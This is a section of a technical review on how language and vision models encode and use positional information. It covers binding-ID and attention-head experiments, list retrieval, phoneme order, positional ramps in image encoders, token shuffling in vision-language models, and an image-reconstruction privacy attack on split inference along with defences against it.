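Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds one vector to the activations of the first person and place, and another to those of the second pair. They call these vectors binding IDs. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the place with the same ID as "Bob".

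They estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging activations over 500 samples, then used it to swap the two places' IDs. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, which means the model almost always gave the other person's city. Swapping the people's IDs had the same effect. Swapping both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only a match between IDs matters. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

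This result is a full switch to the predicted answer, but it doesn't show what the IDs encode. The second place always has the same token index in this template, so the average difference could reflect token index as well as order. To help separate the two, Feng and Steinhardt ran a transfer experiment with three pairs, replacing the ID differences with ones from a task that lists all the people before all the places. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 88% for the original task's differences and 33% for guessing. The spacing of the names differs between the two tasks, so exact token indices can't explain the transfer.

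IDs could also encode particular names. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) guards against this in a similar experiment by estimating the ID vectors on half of the names and testing them on the other half.

A probe could easily miss the importance of an ID. "Bob" comes before "Rome", so under the causal mask the activation at "Bob" cannot contain the city. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that such an activation can still serve as an address, which a later token associates with the value.

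Models don't use binding IDs for every task. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice task in which the letters A and C stood for "Negative" and "Positive". They then copied in activations from a prompt with the letters exchanged. Copying only the activations at the end of each option, where the text was identical in both prompts, almost completely switched the answers. The two words were in the same order in both prompts, so an order tag can't explain the switch. The activation at the end of each option seems to hold the letter itself.

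### First name or second name

GPT-2 small uses a signal about order when it completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the attention heads involved:

1. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the token after it, and write information about where it was.
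2. At the last token, four later heads read this information and pass it on.
3. Other heads use it in their queries. They attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output.

The four heads in the middle could be passing on the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by replacing the four heads' outputs on the original sentence with the same heads' outputs on other sentences, called donor sentences. The table gives an example of each kind of donor sentence and the average score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one.

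| Donor sentence | Position signal | Name signal | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| Anna and Tom … Anna gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | original | reversed | 1.77 |
| Mary and John … John gave | reversed | original | −0.99 |
| Tom and Anna … Anna gave | reversed | unrelated | −1.96 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

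Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name, while reversing the name signal alone is not. If $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{name}}$ are 1 for an original signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for an unrelated one, the score difference is roughly

$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\text{name}}.$$

This formula misses the six measured values by about 0.28 on average. Wang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the earlier heads at the second "John". Changing the position signal there did at least 88% as much damage as changing it in the four later heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions did less than 8% as much damage.

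The position signal could still describe a token index, an offset or an order. When Wang and colleagues took the signal from sentences with a longer opening, which shifts the names to later token indices, the score difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before. This is evidence against a token index. They expected the signal to be mostly the offset between the two mentions of "John", but the longer opening changed neither that offset nor the order of the names, so this test can't distinguish the two.

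Nanda reports in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* that the signal also works when copied between prompt templates in which the names have different token indices, and he credits the observation to Alexandre Variengien. This favours order of mention if the offsets also differ between the templates. A more direct test would take the signal from "John and Mary went home. John gave a bottle of milk to" and copy it into the original sentence. The second "John" comes six tokens after the first in the new sentence, but in the original it comes eight tokens after the first "John" and six after "Mary". If the signal encodes "six tokens back", copying it would lower attention to "Mary" and make GPT-2 answer "John", whereas if it encodes "first name", the answer would still be "Mary".

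Nanda suggested that models may compute many such positions internally, such as "fourth word in the sentence", and looked for one in GPT-2 small. He gave the model a fixed opening followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long, and trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 3 to predict which of the seven words a token belonged to. Among tokens with the same token index, the probe's predictions clearly tended towards the correct word, especially for the first few words.

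Nanda warns that he spent only a few hours on this work. Word count and token index were still correlated in his data, and he did not test whether GPT-2 uses the directions the probe found. The name-order signal and the word count may therefore both be decodable from the same model, but there is experimental evidence that the model uses the name-order signal and none yet for the word count.

### Order against name in longer lists

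Tests with two or three pairs don't show how a model finds items in the middle of a longer list, because every item is at or near one end. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 items and designed swaps in which order competes with two other ways of finding the answer.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Alice, Paris | Bob, Rome | Carol, Oslo | Dan, Cairo | Where does Dan live? |
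| Donor | Alice, Oslo | Carol, Rome | Bob, Paris | Dan, Cairo | Where does Bob live? |

The experimenter copies the donor's last-token activation into the recipient at the last layer before the model retrieves an answer. Bob is third in the donor, so a model that retrieves by order will answer "Oslo", the third city in the recipient. A model that retrieves by name will look up Bob and answer "Rome". The activation may also contain a pointer to the donor's answer, which would give "Paris". If copying the activation has no effect, the answer stays "Cairo".

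To answer a question such as "Who lives in Rome?", the model first has to get a pointer to "Bob" from the activation at "Rome". The activation at "Bob" cannot contain "Rome", so the model can't find the answer by searching the people's activations for that city.

The model could also have answered "Paris" because the donor had already retrieved its answer and the experimenter had copied the finished word. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donors whose answer didn't appear in the recipient. When they copied the activation at their chosen layer, the model did not give the donor's answer, as we would expect if the activation held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied it one layer later, the model did give the donor's answer.

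Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested every model on two tasks and two of the models on ten. With 20 items in Gemma-2-2B, order determined the answer almost every time when it indicated the first or last item, but only about 20% of the time when it indicated a middle item. Many of the other answers in the middle were items close to the one indicated. The name and the pointer, by contrast, each picked out one item sharply. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the order experiment in the same model and also found that order worked well at the ends of a list and much worse in the middle.

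To measure how the three signals combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave item $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items selected by order, name and pointer, respectively. The order term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the item's place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds to only one item's score. The weights were fitted to Gemma-2-2B's answers on one task, and predicted probabilities were compared with actual ones on held-out combinations, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the results averaged over the three places in a sentence where the answer can appear.

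| Terms in the formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Order, name and pointer | 0.95 |
| The same, but order selects exactly one item | 0.85 |
| Order only, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Name and pointer only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Order only, selecting exactly one item | 0.44 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the gap between 0.95 and 0.44, but well over half of it disappears when the order term can be imprecise. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the order signal is imprecise than that it is minor. They also come from swaps that force the three signals to disagree. In ordinary text all three select the same item, so the experiment doesn't show how much removing any one of them would hurt performance.

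Lists with more items are also longer, so token distance could have caused the weakness in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened shorter lists with filler sentences until they matched the length of a 20-item list. The results stayed close to those without filler, which suggests that the number of items matters more than the number of tokens. Randomly varying the wording of each item, which also varies the token indices, made no real difference either.

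A gap of 10,000 filler tokens did weaken both the order signal and the name signal in Gemma-2-2B. The order signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first item.

In these experiments, what can be decoded agrees fairly well with what the model uses. Linear probes easily separated the first and last items, but the middle ones overlapped, more so in longer lists. Feng and Steinhardt had found something similar when they varied binding IDs by hand in LLaMA-13B. When the two IDs were close together, the model did little better than chance at matching people to places.

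Attention may also carry order and name separately. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) estimates one subspace of the queries and keys for order and another for the name, so that experimenters can intervene on each. To estimate the order subspace, it contrasts the box in the same place in the list as the queried object with boxes in other places. It then tests the subspace on objects not used in the estimate.

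### How a network stores the order of sounds

A model that clearly uses order could encode it in several geometries. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) compares some of them in a network that repeats English words. The network reads a word one phoneme (speech sound) at a time and must keep "gum" distinct from "mug". Because it is a recurrent network, not a transformer, it has to hold the whole word in a single state of 256 numbers.

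They tested three main hypotheses:

- In the "onion" account, which Csordás and colleagues proposed in 2024, a phoneme's direction in the state encodes which phoneme it is, and its scale encodes its position.
- In the "spiral" account, the scale shrinks with position and the direction also rotates.
- In the subspace account, each position has its own set of directions.

Measurements showed that each phoneme changed the network's state less the later it came, which fits both the onion and the spiral. The changes caused by the same phoneme at two positions also differed more in direction the further apart the positions were. This suggests a rotation, but the influence of neighbouring phonemes could produce the same pattern.

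Momeni and colleagues therefore edited the state so that it should encode a word with one phoneme replaced, and checked whether the network then produced exactly that word. For the onion and the spiral, the edit at position $p$ was

$$z' = z+\phi(p)\odot(x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}}),$$

where $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are vectors for the two phonemes and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each hypothesis specifies how $\phi$ may change with position. For the subspace account, they instead replaced part of the state with the same part from another sequence. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the intended sequence.

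| Hypothesis | Invented word as target | Real word as target |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| One subspace per two neighbouring positions | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Onion | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Spiral | 72.3% | 92.7% |

The spiral does best, mainly because the onion fails more often from the fourth position onwards. The edit depends only on the position and the two phonemes, so neighbouring sounds cannot explain the spiral's advantage. Whether a rotation helps depends on the rest of the formula. Adding one raised accuracy from 64% to 72% for a steadily shrinking scale, but lowered it from 65% to 62% for the onion's formula, which also includes a linear drift.

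Because $\phi$ was trained to produce the intended output, there is some risk of the subspace-patching illusion. The risk is smaller when all positions share a simple rule than when each is fitted freely. Edits with almost no such constraint reached 78%, so the spiral comes fairly close to the best result for this kind of edit.

The scores depended heavily on the choice of words. When the original and the target were both real words, the onion scored 99.4% and the spiral 99.6%, which is too close to distinguish them. With invented targets, some failures come from the network's difficulty with unusual sound sequences. Excluding targets with three-phoneme sequences absent from the training words raised the spiral's score from 72% to 87%.

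Momeni and colleagues also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. Later in a word, the response changed less from one phoneme to the next (correlation −0.38). The onion and the spiral both predict this, and the researchers could not test for a rotation with these data. Because the study included no intervention, it shows that this positional information is available in the cortex, but not that other parts of the brain use it.

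### Making the candidates disagree

The most informative experiments use inputs on which the candidate kinds of position predict different outputs. The same approach can separate more candidates in the example about Alice and Bob. Suppose the recipient is "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Carol lives in Oslo. Dan lives in Cairo. Eve lives in Lima. Where does Eve live?" and the donor is "It rained all day and the streets were empty. Bob lives in Madrid. Frank lives in Dublin. Where does Bob live?"

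In the donor, Bob is the first person mentioned, at token index 11, ten tokens before the question. Just before retrieval, the experimenter copies the donor's activation at the last token into the recipient, then reads the recipient's answer.

| Answer | What the model followed |
|---|---|
| Paris | Order of mention (first person) |
| Rome | The name "Bob" |
| Oslo | Token index 11 |
| Cairo | Distance back from the question |
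| Lima | Nothing in the copied activation |
| Madrid | The donor's finished answer, so the edit came too late |

The answer "Cairo" would still be ambiguous, because Dan is ten tokens before the question and also the second person from the end, just as Bob is in the donor. A longer sentence about Frank would separate these two positions. One pair of texts is not enough, because here the order signal points to the first person, where order worked best in the longer lists. Experimenters should let every candidate point to every place in the list, including the middle, and count how often the output follows each candidate.

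## Position that one system carries and another reads

In most of the experiments so far, the layers that carry position and the layers that might use it belong to one trained model. But many vision transformers serve as encoders whose output goes to a separate system, such as a small classifier, a language model or an attacker's program. In Harding's account, whether information is used depends on the downstream part of the system, and different people can attach different downstream parts to the same encoder. A claim that position goes unused must therefore specify both the task and the system that reads the activations.

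### Ramps in images without a layout

Pawlowsky and colleagues measured position in the output of several encoders using 100 electron microscope images of cross-sections of batteries and alloys. These images often look much the same everywhere, so where a patch lies gives no clue to which material it shows. In ordinary photographs, a regression could have used the sky to predict vertical position. For each image, they fitted a linear regression from the patches' activations to ramps, values that rise steadily from 0 at one edge to 1 at the other. They fitted it on about 2.5% of the patches and tested it on the rest.

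The table gives the average $R^2$ for predicting both coordinates, including for photographs of textures and for white noise. A negative score means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average position.

| Encoder | Microscope images | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
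| Segment Anything | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| DeiT | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

When the researchers replaced the ramp with a random pattern, the scores were low, so the regression could not fit just any pattern. Part of the code is the same from image to image. With DINOv2, a regression fitted on one microscope image scored 0.80 on other patches of that image and 0.59 on a different image.

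The scores measure how easily a system can learn to pick up position from a few examples, which is all that materials scientists often have when they use these encoders. The regression learns from only about 60 of the roughly 2,500 patches in a 700-pixel image, far fewer than the hundreds of numbers in each activation, so the low scores at the bottom of the table don't show that position is absent.

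### Two classifiers on one encoder

To segment a microscope image, a researcher scribbles on a few areas of each material and trains a classifier to label the remaining pixels. If the scribbles on one material are mostly on the left, the classifier can learn to identify that material by its position instead of its appearance. When Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a classifier on DINOv2's activations, its segmentations of battery images missed some materials in the centre or at the bottom.

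They then retrained DINOv2 without its position embeddings, using a two-dimensional version of ALiBi that lowers attention between distant patches. Distances wrap round, so the left edge counts as next to the right edge. Every patch in a uniform image then has the same surroundings, with no border like the one that seems to reveal absolute position in rotary models. The retrained model learned to reproduce the original DINOv2's output on ordinary photographs, except for the four most positional numbers in each activation, which the researchers set to zero.

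The ramp score on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06. Retraining with sinusoidal embeddings instead brought the ramps back, so further training alone doesn't remove them. Zeroing the four numbers in the original model lowered its score only to 0.84.

The researchers trained classifiers from scribbles on five alloy images and tested them on 17 others. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. With the fewest scribbles, overlap was 0.29 for the original DINOv2 and 0.57 for the retrained model. With more scribbles, their best scores were 0.69 and 0.75. Retraining may have removed other flaws along with the ramps, and testing the sinusoidal version on the same images would have helped to separate the effects of these changes.

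A classifier with plenty of training data seems to ignore the ramps. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's activations for a standard set of labelled photographs, and it scored 0.762. They then shifted each test image, wrapping it around at the edges, and shifted the activations back before classifying them. Each patch then had the ramp values of a different position, but the classifier still scored 0.760. They don't give the size of the shift, and a shift of only a few patches would be a weak test. Still, it makes sense that a classifier trained on many varied photographs would learn that position is a poor guide to what an object is.

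Removing the ramps has a drawback. When the researchers enlarged an image to 1,246 pixels, the retrained model's activations followed local colour and texture more than whole objects, while the original model's still grouped the parts of an object together.

### Shuffling the tokens that a language model receives

A later system can also fail to use positional information that it might need. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision–language model, uses a CLIP encoder to turn an image into 576 tokens, then passes them to a language model along with a question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled these tokens before passing them to the language model.

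| Test | Intact | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions about images | 78.20% | 77.35% |
| POPE, whether an object is present | 87.30% | 87.10% |
| GQA, objects and their relations | 61.36% | 58.62% |
| CV-Bench 2D, spatial relations and counting | 56.59% | 56.26% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the model tends to treat an image as a "bag of tokens". But they acknowledge that these tests may require little knowledge of layout. When they averaged all 576 tokens into one and retrained the model, it lost at most 8.5 points on the benchmarks they tried.

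The same language model does depend on token order for other tasks. In an experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 drew almost no correct boxes around objects after the tokens were shuffled. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also cites a result from Qi's group in which shuffling sharply lowered accuracy on synthetic images that offer no shortcuts.

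### Are the image vectors too long?

Qi and colleagues blame a mismatch in size. Image vectors enter the language model with lengths from about 10 to 1,000, while text vectors have lengths of about 1 or less. They argue that such long vectors would attract too much attention, so training scales their scores down and leaves image tokens with small attention weights. If image token $j$ has score $s_j$ and weight $\alpha_j$, and $\phi$ is the rotation angle that encodes position, then

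$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial \phi}=\alpha_j\left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \phi}-\sum_k \alpha_k\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \phi}\right).$$

A small weight therefore changes little when the angle changes.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that attention stops depending on position. The ratio between the weights of two image tokens is $e^{s_i-s_j}$, however little attention the image gets in total. A head can still give more weight to tokens from one side of the image unless training has also shrunk the differences between their scores. LLaVA's language model also rescales each vector before computing queries and keys, so a long vector doesn't automatically get a high score. Length could still matter because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, and an update of ordinary size barely changes the direction of a very long vector.

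As a fix, Qi and colleagues rescaled the image vectors to the typical length of text vectors and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3% on their synthetic images of coloured shapes, and from 56.6% to 59.9% on CV-Bench 2D. But it fell from 34.4% to 32.8% on synthetic questions about the relative positions of objects identified only by shape. When they also added activations from the encoder's earlier layers, accuracy on the synthetic images rose to 64.8%. They suggest that these activations contain enough spatial detail to reduce the language model's need for token positions.

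Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the rescaled model uses token order more, since it might just recognise objects better. If rescaling works as intended, shuffling the tokens should lower the rescaled model's accuracy more than the original's.

Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, suspect that models lose spatial information when they flatten an image into a single row of tokens. They trained LLaVA with four different encoders, each with and without two-dimensional rotary encoding. The table shows accuracy without this encoding, then with it. VSR consists of true-or-false statements about spatial relations, so guessing would score about 50%.

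| Encoder | CV-Bench 2D | VSR | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% → 44.3% | 55.8% → 57.2% | 46.8% → 29.0% |
| SigLIP | 41.2% → 42.5% | 54.9% → 57.7% | 58.1% → 48.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 44.2% → 41.5% | 52.7% → 56.5% | 53.2% → 40.2% |
| AIMv2 | 46.6% → 43.2% | 56.2% → 60.3% | 73.9% → 71.9% |

Supplying position in two dimensions helped a little on VSR but made counting worse with every encoder. A missing position signal alone therefore can't explain these models' spatial errors. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), another controlled study of LLaVA, states that evidence isolating the role of positional structure is limited.

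### Mirroring the encoder's positions

Shuffling the image tokens doesn't change their vectors, which keep any position information the encoder put there. So a language model could ignore the order of the tokens and still use the position information in their vectors. Cui and colleagues tested this in newer vision–language models by mirroring the encoder's column positions. In a grid $W$ patches wide, the patch in column $w$ gets the position for column $W-1-w$, while its pixels and its place in the language model's input stay the same.

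Permuting positions is equivalent to moving patches, so this is nearly the same as moving every patch to the mirrored column and then reversing the column order of the tokens that reach the language model. The encoder's positions and the token order now place different objects on the left, so the model's answer shows which of the two it follows.

The table gives the percentage of left–right answers on CV-Bench that changed. The figures include only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original image and its mirror image, except for the 2.9%, which covers all left–right questions.

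| Model | Encoder positions mirrored | Language model's position indices mirrored | Token order mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The test of position indices is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because mirroring its column indices changes no rotation angle by more than 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B, the average change is 0.32 radians, but the answers still hardly change.

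Because each question had only two possible answers, any damage to the encoder's position signal could also change many answers. Cui and colleagues therefore tried random permutations of the columns. Permutations that reversed the order of the two objects changed 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than those that preserved it, but even the order-preserving ones changed many. On a second benchmark with four possible answers, mirroring the encoder's positions switched "left" and "right" in 72–95% of cases in these three models. This comes close to meeting the definition of use, because the new position predicts the new answer.

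The language model may still use token order when the encoder's signal is missing. Removing the encoder's column positions reduced left–right accuracy to about 50% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B. Each model still answered some questions correctly for both the original and the mirrored image, though fewer than 50. Mirroring the token order and indices together changed about 30% of those answers, which suggests a weak backup that removing one signal at a time can miss.

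Cui and colleagues didn't mirror the encoder positions in LLaVA-1.5, so their results don't establish how that model answers Qi's questions. The task matters too. Token order hardly affects left–right answers in InternVL3-2B, but in Schaumlöffel's experiment the related InternVL3.5 8B rarely placed a box correctly after the tokens were shuffled. The models and the edits differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, an experiment with left–right questions can't establish that a language model ignores token order when it gives coordinates.

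### Recovering an image from shuffled tokens

Some applications run a vision transformer's first layers on a phone or camera and send the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The device can shuffle the patch tokens before sending them to try to hide the image. The server still produces the same label, because the position embeddings are already part of the vectors and the remaining layers don't depend on token order.

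In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) tested whether shuffling tokens stops a curious server operator from reconstructing the image. They used a standard image decoder, which expects tokens in grid order. Shuffling lowered the average structural similarity between the original and reconstructed images from 0.700 to 0.246, where 1 means identical.

They then built an attack that restores the order first:

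1. A small transformer, trained on activations from other images, predicts which of the 196 places each token came from.
2. The attack puts the tokens back in those places, and a second network fills any gaps.
3. The standard decoder turns the restored grid into an image.

At many of the layers tested, this attack reconstructed shuffled images about as well as the standard decoder reconstructed unshuffled ones. A linear probe predicted the tokens' original positions almost perfectly in early layers but did much worse in deep ones, while the small transformer remained accurate. The small transformer may do better because it can compare all the tokens and infer their positions from how their contents fit together.

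A position predictor's accuracy is directly relevant to the privacy risk, even though it is weak evidence about what the classifier uses. An attacker can exploit position information whether or not the classifier uses it, and whether it comes from the embeddings or the image content.

As a defence, Leggio and colleagues removed the position embeddings on the device and retrained its layers one at a time, so that the unchanged server would still give nearly the same answers. They also tried a stronger version that trains the device's layers to defeat a position predictor. The table gives results for shuffled tokens sent after the eighth layer, with the attack retrained against each defence.

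| Model | Defence | Similarity of reconstruction | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Embeddings removed | 0.355 | 81.3% |
| Supervised | Also trained to hide position | 0.211 | 68.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | Embeddings removed | 0.501 | 72.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | Also trained to hide position | 0.377 | 71.0% |

Hiding position lowers the supervised model's accuracy by 12.9 points. This may be because the classifier depends on the spatial information that the training suppresses, but the training could also damage other information. The masked autoencoder's accuracy falls by only 1 point, though its images remain easier to reconstruct.

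The standard decoder failed on shuffled tokens because of its assumption about token order, but the failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence of privacy. Researchers can test the claim that a classifier doesn't use position by intervening on the classifier, because the claim is about one known system. A privacy claim also has to cover attackers that nobody has built yet, so a failed attack is evidence of privacy only against attackers with similar methods, training data and computing power.
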